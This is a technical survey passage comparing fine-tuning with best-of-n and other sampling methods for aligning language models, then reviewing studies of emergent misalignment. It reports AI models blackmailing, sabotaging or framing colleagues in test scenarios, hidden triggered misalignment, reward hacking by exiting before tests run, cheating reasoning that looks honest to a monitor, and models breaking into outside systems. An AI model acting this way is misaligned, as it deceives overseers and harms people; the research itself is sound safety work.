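Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws responses from the base model, keeps those that pass a test, and trains on them as if they were human-written examples. The kept responses are exact samples from the yes-or-no target p0(y) b(y)/Z, so training minimizes KL(target || π). Developers can also train on the winners of best-of-n, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models. This minimizes KL(π_n || π), where π_n is the best-of-n distribution, so even perfect training would produce π_n, not p*. To target p*, developers would have to select responses by importance weight, as soft best-of-n does.

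This method has little to train on when few responses pass. In the test by Kim and colleagues that required the word "amazing", it stopped improving after a while. Distributional policy gradient (DPG), which draws samples from the model being trained, kept getting closer to the target. Drawing from the improved model is not enough by itself, because filtered samples from a model π follow π(y) b(y) and so reproduce any distortions π already has. DPG corrects for these with its importance weights.

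Filtering is also a weak way to teach a model to avoid something. If 99.9% of the base model's responses already pass, filtering removes only one response in a thousand, so the filtered set is almost the same as an ordinary sample. Kim and colleagues point out that the filtered data contain no explicit examples of what to avoid, and they expect that training would need a huge dataset.

### Imitating best-of-n

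Some methods from 2024 try to imitate best-of-n more closely than plain training on its winning responses does. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to minimize KL(π || π_n), where π is the model being trained and π_n is the best-of-n distribution. BOND (Sessa and colleagues, 2024) minimizes a weighted average of the divergences in both directions. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarization model to imitate best-of-8, equal weights reduced both divergences, and the model's responses ranked much higher than after training on the winning responses alone.

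Both methods have to estimate each response's rank among the base model's responses from a limited number of draws. This is risky for large n because π_n depends on the rank to the power n − 1. With 16 draws, a response whose true rank is 0.9 has an 18.5% chance of scoring at least as high as all of them, which would make its estimated rank 1. That error overrates the response by a factor of 1.4 at n = 4 and about 760 at n = 64.

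Sessa and colleagues avoid large n by repeating best-of-2. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 distribution is the best of four from the original, so if the model imitates best-of-2 perfectly in each round, M rounds give best-of-2ᴹ. Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, replaces the fixed rounds with a reference model that slowly follows the model in training. For each prompt, it draws two responses from the reference model and one from the model in training, and penalizes the trained model's response by log 16 if it scores below both of the others. With this penalty alone, the target distribution multiplies the reference model's probability of the worst responses by 0.12 and of the best by 1.91. Exact best-of-2 would multiply them by 0 and 2, so the approximation is good for one round.

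In tests on Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved higher reward for a given KL divergence than ordinary policy-gradient training at four penalty strengths. Google used it for several released models, including Gemma 1.1. Sessa and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose a penalty strength in advance, but the developer must instead choose when to stop. In the toy case where the reward model overrates D, four perfect rounds give best-of-16, which is almost ideal, while eight give best-of-256, which is worse than the base model.

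BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, trains on the best and worst of n responses. One part of its loss raises the likelihood of the best response. The other part trains the log-ratio log(π(y)/p0(y)) to be higher for the best response than for the worst by a fixed amount, (n−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)). This is the average gap under π_n, about 18.1 nats for n = 8. But the gap under π_n varies from pair to pair, so matching a fixed gap is not the same as matching π_n. For n = 2, minimizing the second part alone multiplies base probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(2 × rank). The lowest-ranked responses then have 31% of their base probability, whereas under best-of-2 they would have almost none.

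In a dialogue test with n = 8, BoNBoN had a much higher win rate than other trained models whose response lengths had changed as little. Amini and colleagues compared the trained methods on writing positive movie reviews, plotting win rate and reward separately against KL divergence. Their method accounted for half of the best trade-offs in each plot, while BoNBoN accounted for 4% in one plot and 7% in the other. Training only on the winning responses gave poor trade-offs, and best-of-n sampling itself still did better than every method trained to imitate it.

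Imitation also loses the guarantee that no response becomes more than n times as likely as before, because the trained network only approximates the best-of-n distribution π_n.

### Sampling from the fine-tuned model

Instead of relying on a single draw from the fine-tuned model, a developer can use the model as a proposal. Kim and colleagues do this for yes-or-no constraints with a method called GUARD, motivated by their theorem that a language model cannot always represent the constrained target exactly. GUARD trains a proposal a′ to approximate the target g, then draws from a′ until a response passes. Its output distribution is

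g′(y) = a′(y) b(y) / AR,

where AR, the acceptance rate, is the probability that a draw from a′ passes. Every response that g can produce has b(y) = 1, so

KL(g || g′) = E_g[ log( g(y) AR / a′(y) ) ] = KL(g || a′) + log AR.

Rearranging gives GUARD's identity:

KL(g || a′) = KL(g || g′) − log AR.

The proposal's divergence from the target, KL(g || a′), is the sum of the output's remaining error and the log of the average number of draws. Neither term can be negative, so training that lowers this divergence lowers an upper bound on both.

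In the toy case, suppose only C and D pass, so the target gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The next table compares the base model with two trained proposals that pass half the time. One gives C a probability of 0.49 and D 0.01, and the other gives them 0.499 and 0.001.

| Proposal | KL(g \|\| a′) | −log AR | KL(g \|\| g′) | D's share of output | Draws for exact sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
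| Base model | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| Trained, D at 1% | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 2% | 10 |
| Trained, D at 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 100 |

Training cuts the average number of draws from ten to two. However, filtering removes A and B but keeps the trained model's ratio of C to D, so it does not restore D's share. Drawing more responses would not help, because every response that passes has the same chance of acceptance.

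### What importance weights would add

To restore the target, the sampler must give each response an importance weight of p0(y) b(y)/a′(y), which is larger for responses that training made too rare. With the first trained proposal, the weights are 0.18 for C and 1 for D. A sampler that always accepts D and accepts C 18% of the time follows the target exactly. But it needs ten draws on average, as many as with the base model, because training did not make D more common.

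Exact sampling takes a hundred draws with the second trained proposal. This proposal is much closer to the target than the base model is, as measured by KL(g || a′), but it is a worse starting point for exact sampling because the number of draws depends on the largest ratio of target probability to proposal probability.

Reweighting a fixed pool has the same problem. About 90% of pools of 100 draws from the second trained proposal contain no D, so C gets all the weight. The effective sample size does not reveal this error. In a pool with one D, that D has weight 10 and each of about 50 Cs has weight 0.18, so D's share is just over half, five times its correct value.

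A graded reward also needs importance weights, because running soft best-of-n on a fine-tuned model counts the reward twice. If the model has reached p*, reweighting its responses by exp(r(y)/β) gives a distribution proportional to p0(y) exp(2r(y)/β), which is the target at half the temperature. At β = 1 in the toy case with all four responses allowed, this would raise D's probability from 21% to 79%. Importance weights avoid the double counting because they divide by π(y), which already includes the reward.

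### GUARD's experiments

In the first experiment, the "amazing" test, training raised the acceptance rate from 0.0023 to 0.416, which reduces the average number of draws per answer from 435 to 2.4. Counting only generated texts, the draws saved would equal the 800,000 used in training after about 1,850 answers. KL(g || g′) was 0.633 nats, so by the identity the proposal was about 1.51 nats from the target, compared with 6.07 for the base model.

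Kim and colleagues call the distortion minimal, which is too generous, since a divergence of 0.633 nats allows a total variation distance of up to 0.56. On other measures, the outputs were close to exact samples from the target. The average similarity between pairs of outputs was 0.372, against 0.365 for exact samples, and "amazing" appeared throughout the text in both. When the proposal was the base model with an instruction to use the word, similarity rose to 0.488 and the word clustered near the beginning. A cruder sampler, which wrote "amazing" as the last token if it had not yet appeared, was 6.06 nats from the target.

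The second experiment used a GPT-2 model trained on short stories. The model was given two unhappy opening sentences and had to end the story with a sentence that a classifier rated above 0.98 for positive sentiment. Training the proposal raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306, which reduced the average number of draws per accepted story from 200 to about 3.3. Kim and colleagues plot the divergence for this task without giving a number, but the trained proposal again came much closer to the target than prompting did. By one measure, wording overlap between outputs was 0.753 for the trained proposal, 0.744 for exact samples and 0.827 for prompting. Prompted stories turned cheerful abruptly and too early.

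Another experiment tested weights on the "amazing" task, starting from a deliberately poor proposal with KL(g || g′) of about 2 nats. Divergence was measured from where the word appeared in the text, which can only understate the true value. Compared with plain filtering, halving the measured divergence took 1.36 times as much sampling with quasi-rejection sampling, which caps the largest weights, and 10 times as much with a Metropolis–Hastings chain. Cutting it to a tenth took about 10 and 50 times as much, respectively. A modest correction could therefore take little extra sampling, but an accurate one used up much of the sampling that training had saved.

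### Training with the sampler in mind

The model that gives the best single response is not necessarily the best one to use with best-of-n sampling. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) therefore includes the sampler in the training objective. For best-of-n, it maximizes the probability that the best of n responses from the trained model π beats the best of n from the base model p0, minus a penalty of β KL(π || p0).

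They prove that the solution is also the solution of an ordinary KL-regularized problem with a transformed reward R. At the optimum, R(y) is the rate at which the win rate after sampling would change if the model gave y a little more probability. This definition is circular, because R depends on the optimal policy and the optimal policy depends on R. For best-of-n the circle is manageable, since only ranks matter. If u is a response's rank under the base model and F(v) is the probability that the trained model's response has rank at most v, then

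R(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ vⁿ⁻¹ dv.

A computer can alternate between updating R and updating F until they agree, without running a language model.

This reward gives more weight to improving responses that are already good. With n = 4 and a penalty strong enough to keep the trained model close to the base model, F(v) is approximately v. Improving a response from rank 0.1 to rank 0.5 then raises R by only 0.018, because the sampler would almost certainly discard either version, while improving it from 0.9 to 1 raises R by 1.19. The log of the rank, which BOND uses, has the opposite emphasis, with gains of 1.61 and 0.11 for the same two improvements. The log reward is nearly ideal when users receive one draw, but with best-of-4 it directs training effort towards removing bad responses that the sampler would have discarded anyway.

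The priorities reverse when an attacker sends a harmful request n times and keeps the worst response. The transformed reward then mostly emphasizes the lowest ranks, so training concentrates on preventing the worst failures.

Balashankar and colleagues estimate each response's rank u by comparing the response with 100 draws from the base model, then use exp(10u) as the reward for best-of-4 and −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4. The estimates are accurate enough for this purpose, although at a rank of 0.95 the typical error is about 0.02, which changes exp(10u) by roughly a quarter.

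They trained Google's PaLM-2 S model and used a larger model as the judge. Compared with the best competing method at similar KL divergence, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on summarization, and the worst-of-4 win rate was up to 5% higher on harmless dialogue. The judge agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The method optimizes win rate after sampling, so its outputs follow neither p* nor the π_n of the original base model. If the provider later returns single draws to save money, the model will have been trained for the wrong task.

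### Learning twists is also amortization

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) combines inference-time sampling with training when its twist function is learned. A sampler could estimate the optimal twist for each request by generating many endings for every partial response. Learning the twist amortizes this work by moving it into training, without changing the base model's weights.

Zhao and colleagues learn twists by contrastive twist learning. At each length t, a twist ψ defines a distribution over beginnings, π_t, proportional to p0(y₁:ₜ) ψ(y₁:ₜ). Training minimizes KL(target || π_t), summed over all lengths, where "target" means the target's distribution over beginnings of that length. Descending the gradient moves the twist's parameters in the direction

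E_target[ ∇ log ψ ] − E_π_t[ ∇ log ψ ].

The update raises the twist on beginnings that are more common under the target than under π_t and lowers it on the others. In the two-token version of the toy case, responses begin with u or v. The probabilities of u and v are 0.61 and 0.39 under the base model, and 0.436 and 0.564 under the target. If the twist starts at 1 for both, the update lowers log ψ(u) in proportion to 0.61 − 0.436 = 0.174 and raises log ψ(v) by the same amount. Learning stops when ψ(v) is 2.02 times ψ(u), the ratio of the optimal twists.

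DPG minimizes a divergence in the same direction, but only for complete responses. Zhao and colleagues match responses at every length separately, so that early mistakes are less likely to make SMC discard beginnings that would have led to good responses.

The method needs samples from the target. When none are available, it generates responses with the current twists and reweights them by the true reward, so weight degeneracy can affect learning as well as sampling. If D never appears among those responses, they provide no direct evidence that beginnings leading to D are worth keeping.

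A learned twist can also largely replace a fine-tuned model, because a single draw from the twisted proposal may be close enough to the target. In the infilling task, one twist network took the required continuation as an input, so it handled 2,000 targets without separate training for each. Zhao and colleagues likewise treat a fine-tuned policy as a simple case of SMC, with a learned proposal and no resampling.

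### How much inference to pay for in advance

Sampling and training methods therefore form a scale based on how much of the inference the developer does before a request arrives. Best-of-n from the base model requires none in advance, apart from training the reward model. For SMC with a learned twist, the developer trains a predictor of future reward, and for GUARD, a proposal whose samples are usually accepted. When a model is trained to imitate best-of-n and used for single draws, all of the inference is done in advance.

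The split can be a deliberate choice. Suppose that rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the target has β = 0.25. If training reaches the target for a higher temperature exactly, a sampler can supply the rest by reweighting. The last column gives the exponential law's threshold for that reweighting:

| Temperature reached in training | KL(target \|\| trained model) | Threshold in draws |
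|---|---|---|
| No training | 8 | 2,981 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Training to β = 0.5 covers half the distance in average reward but cuts the required number of draws by a factor of about 400, because that number grows exponentially with the square of the remaining distance. Partial training can therefore make sampling practical without training the model all the way to a low temperature, where a faulty reward does the most damage to every draw. The provider can then use one draw for routine requests and reweight a larger pool when a request justifies it and the reward is reliable.

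## What does each approach change in the model, and what lasts?

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which can affect its responses to any prompt, including prompts that no reward model scored. Sampling changes only which responses reach the user. When the selector doesn't run, the output is an ordinary sample from the base model. A best-of-n system and a fine-tuned model can therefore give the same answers on every tested prompt but behave differently on others.

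Two versions of one model can also differ in this way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers to a standard set of open questions, and it was as accurate as the original on TruthfulQA. The difference appeared when the questions mentioned the sea. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to users who were bored on a fishing trip, but none to users who were bored on a road trip.

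Selecting among an unmodified base model's outputs can't create a new trigger of this kind. It also can't remove one that the base model already has, except on requests where the selector runs and recognizes the bad answer. Both statements follow from how selection works, but how far the effects of fine-tuning spread has to be tested by experiment, and the results vary widely.

### How far does alignment training generalize?

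Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the temptation 22% of the time on average. They trained it further on several kinds of data:

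| Additional training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with responses that explain the ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps only the good responses and trains the model on them. The responses kept for training contained no misbehaviour that the judge, another language model, could detect, yet the trained model still misbehaved 15% of the time. If the judge were reliable and every scenario had the same 22% failure rate, using the judge at inference time to choose between two draws would have cut failures to about 5%. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it depends heavily on the judge. Filtering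 with the preference model from Claude's own RLHF training worked even less well, which Kutasov and colleagues attribute to that model being poor at judging what behaviour is appropriate in such scenarios. A best-of-n system using the same preference model would have the same weakness.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Training on the advice data still had as much effect as training on 28 times as much test-like data. It also gave the best overall score on a broader automated audit, while training on test-like data did not reduce misalignment on held-out audits.

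The advice data differed in both its subject and its responses, which Claude had rewritten to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so most of the improvement depended on the quality of the responses.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training has also reduced other failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. The best methods also reduced these problems on a held-out benchmark, in audits with several turns of conversation, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

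Alignment training can also have a narrow effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage cancer research in a fictional scenario when the AI in it was named Claude. They attribute the original failures largely to safety training that used mostly chats without tools and so had not prepared the model to act as an agent. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about alignment training in general. He writes that it often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His post describes a team's research plans, so this is an expert judgment, not a measured rate.

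The two Anthropic accounts are compatible. The successes in *Teaching Claude Why* came after many variants of the data, some of which barely worked, and were tested in only a limited set of situations. Much broader testing can also miss misbehaviour. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed several incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

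### Can a flawed reward affect other tasks?

Selecting among sampled outputs can over-optimize a flawed reward within a single task, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) confirms this for school math problems. Selection does not change the model's weights, whereas training on such a reward does, and can also change behaviour on unrelated tasks.

MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported this effect in 2025 in models trained on the company's own coding environments. Models that learned to pass the tests by cheating then misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to code. Outsiders could not examine those environments or Claude's weights, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their programming tasks allowed three cheats, including ending the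 program with a success code before the tests ran.

In one setting, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the cheats, then went through reinforcement learning without any hints in the prompt. Both sizes of the open model Olmo learned to cheat:

| Model and run | Overall misalignment | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% |
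| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% |

The control models had the same training with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control, but the result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its control had also become more misaligned. Two OpenAI open models never learned to cheat in this setting. When Golechha and colleagues added hints to the prompt, the larger of the two learned to cheat, and its overall misalignment fell. The documents had also made two of the four models more misaligned before reinforcement learning began. The harm can therefore occur outside Anthropic's systems, but not reliably, and cheating is not its only possible cause.

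A KL penalty did not reliably prevent cheating. With a penalty of β = 0.02, Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often looked like a real attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, its reasoning described the cheat openly, and the model showed more misalignment elsewhere. A developer who monitored only the written reasoning could mistake the model trained with the penalty for the safer one.

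*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) links the spread of misalignment more closely to learning to cheat. Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat but did not rise in runs that never learned to. An inoculation prompt, which presented cheating as acceptable during training, kept misalignment close to the level of those runs.

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can itself trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if the wrong answers in training had come from another model, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written them, similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer triggered misalignment. Training on a model's own samples, as most reinforcement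 learning does, may therefore limit the spread of misalignment without eliminating it.

None of these experiments tested best-of-n sampling with the same flawed reward. It would also select the cheating programs, perhaps very effectively, but it would leave the model's answers to other questions unchanged. That last point is a strong inference, because best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights.

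### Reversibility and removal

Switching off the selector restores the base model exactly, and changing the reward changes the target from the next request onwards. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* credits inference-time methods with adapting flexibly to changing objectives, which also follows from this mechanism. That flexibility doesn't guarantee that the new reward is good.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) combines some of this flexibility with training. It uses flow models, which turn random noise into an output in many small steps. Because the result of a training run applies to only one model, the method trains a small model and uses the difference between its trained and untrained versions as a reward signal for a large, frozen one. Removing the small models restores the large model's original behavior, but each new target requires another small training run.

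Fine-tuning is just as reversible if the developer has kept the old weights and is willing to lose everything the model has learned since. Removing one unwanted trait while keeping the rest is much harder. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, 0.41% (about ten of 2,400) were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The remaining effect was small, but the standard test would have missed most of it.

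Mixing good data with bad from the start hid more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt.

Filtering the training data may not remove a trait either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that Google's Gemini acquires in supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed these traits, while deleting the prompts altogether did not. The traits evidently came from the model that wrote the training responses, through examples that looked harmless. A model trained on best-of-n winners may also pick up habits of the model that generated them, even if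 the selector rejects every visibly bad response. Sampling alone doesn't teach a model the reward's errors, but training on the selected outputs can.

Desirable traits can persist too. Kutasov and colleagues trained several versions of a small Claude model on constitutional documents and high-quality chat data, and these versions kept their advantage over a baseline version throughout subsequent reinforcement learning. This was a fairly easy test of persistence, because the reinforcement learning itself aimed at harmlessness. The researchers don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. In GPT-4o, by contrast, training on the insecure code undid part of the earlier safety training.

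The strongest argument for training is that its effects don't depend on a selector. Anyone who obtains the weights can skip the selector, and a busy server might use single draws to save computation. In either case, a system aligned only by sampling gives base-model answers, while a fine-tuned model keeps what it has learned. This is again an inference from the mechanism. Tests are needed to show whether the learned behaviour is good in those new settings, and the results above show that it sometimes is.

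### Actions that cannot be undone

Best-of-n assumes that the unchosen responses have no effect. An agent that sends emails, edits records or deletes files breaks this assumption if it carries out every candidate plan. Other samplers have the same problem. Sequential Monte Carlo would need a copy of the environment for every copied particle, and a Metropolis–Hastings chain would have to undo each new plan it rejects.

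Sampling works well where the environment can be copied or restored. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025), running several attempts in parallel and selecting one reached 72.6% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, slightly above the human score of 72.36%. *SWE-Replay* (2026) stores the code changes after each step so that programming agents can branch from an earlier one. If an agent has changed anything outside the code, such as by installing a package, the system repeats the original actions instead, though neither technique can undo an action like sending an email.

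When the real system can't be copied, an agent can try out its plans in a simulation. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the result of each proposed action. The simulator can read from the real system but not change it. It can follow a chain of records, each pointing to the next, with few lookups. If each record could point to any of ten others and the chain has three links, four lookups are enough. A simulator that had to choose all its lookups in advance could need about 900 to be right 90% of the time.

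With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, success on retail customer-service tasks rose from 67% with one simulated attempt to 89% with sixteen. A simpler simulator, which predicted each result from a single prompt, reached only 19% with sixteen attempts, so the simulator's accuracy mattered more than the number of attempts. On office tasks involving three applications, the better simulator reached only 23%. Selecting among simulated plans also favours those whose results the simulator overrates, so its errors can act like errors in the reward.

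In two other designs, the system rehearses before it acts. In *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026), a robot's model generates several short action sequences and predicts their results, and a selector picks one. The robot carries it out, observes what happened and plans again. The agent in *EnvACE* (2026) rehearses a task several times, then uses a summary of the rehearsals to guide a single real attempt. Because that attempt is newly generated rather than selected from the rehearsals, the usual best-of-n guarantees don't apply to it.

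A selector can also screen each proposed action before it takes effect. Suppose a task has 200 actions and each has a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm. About 18% of tasks would include at least one harmful action. A check that ran before every action and caught nine out of ten harmful ones would reduce this to about 2%. Fine-tuning could achieve the same reduction without a check by lowering the chance of harm to 0.01% per action. But to show with 95% confidence that the chance was that low, a developer would need to observe about 30,000 representative actions without a failure.
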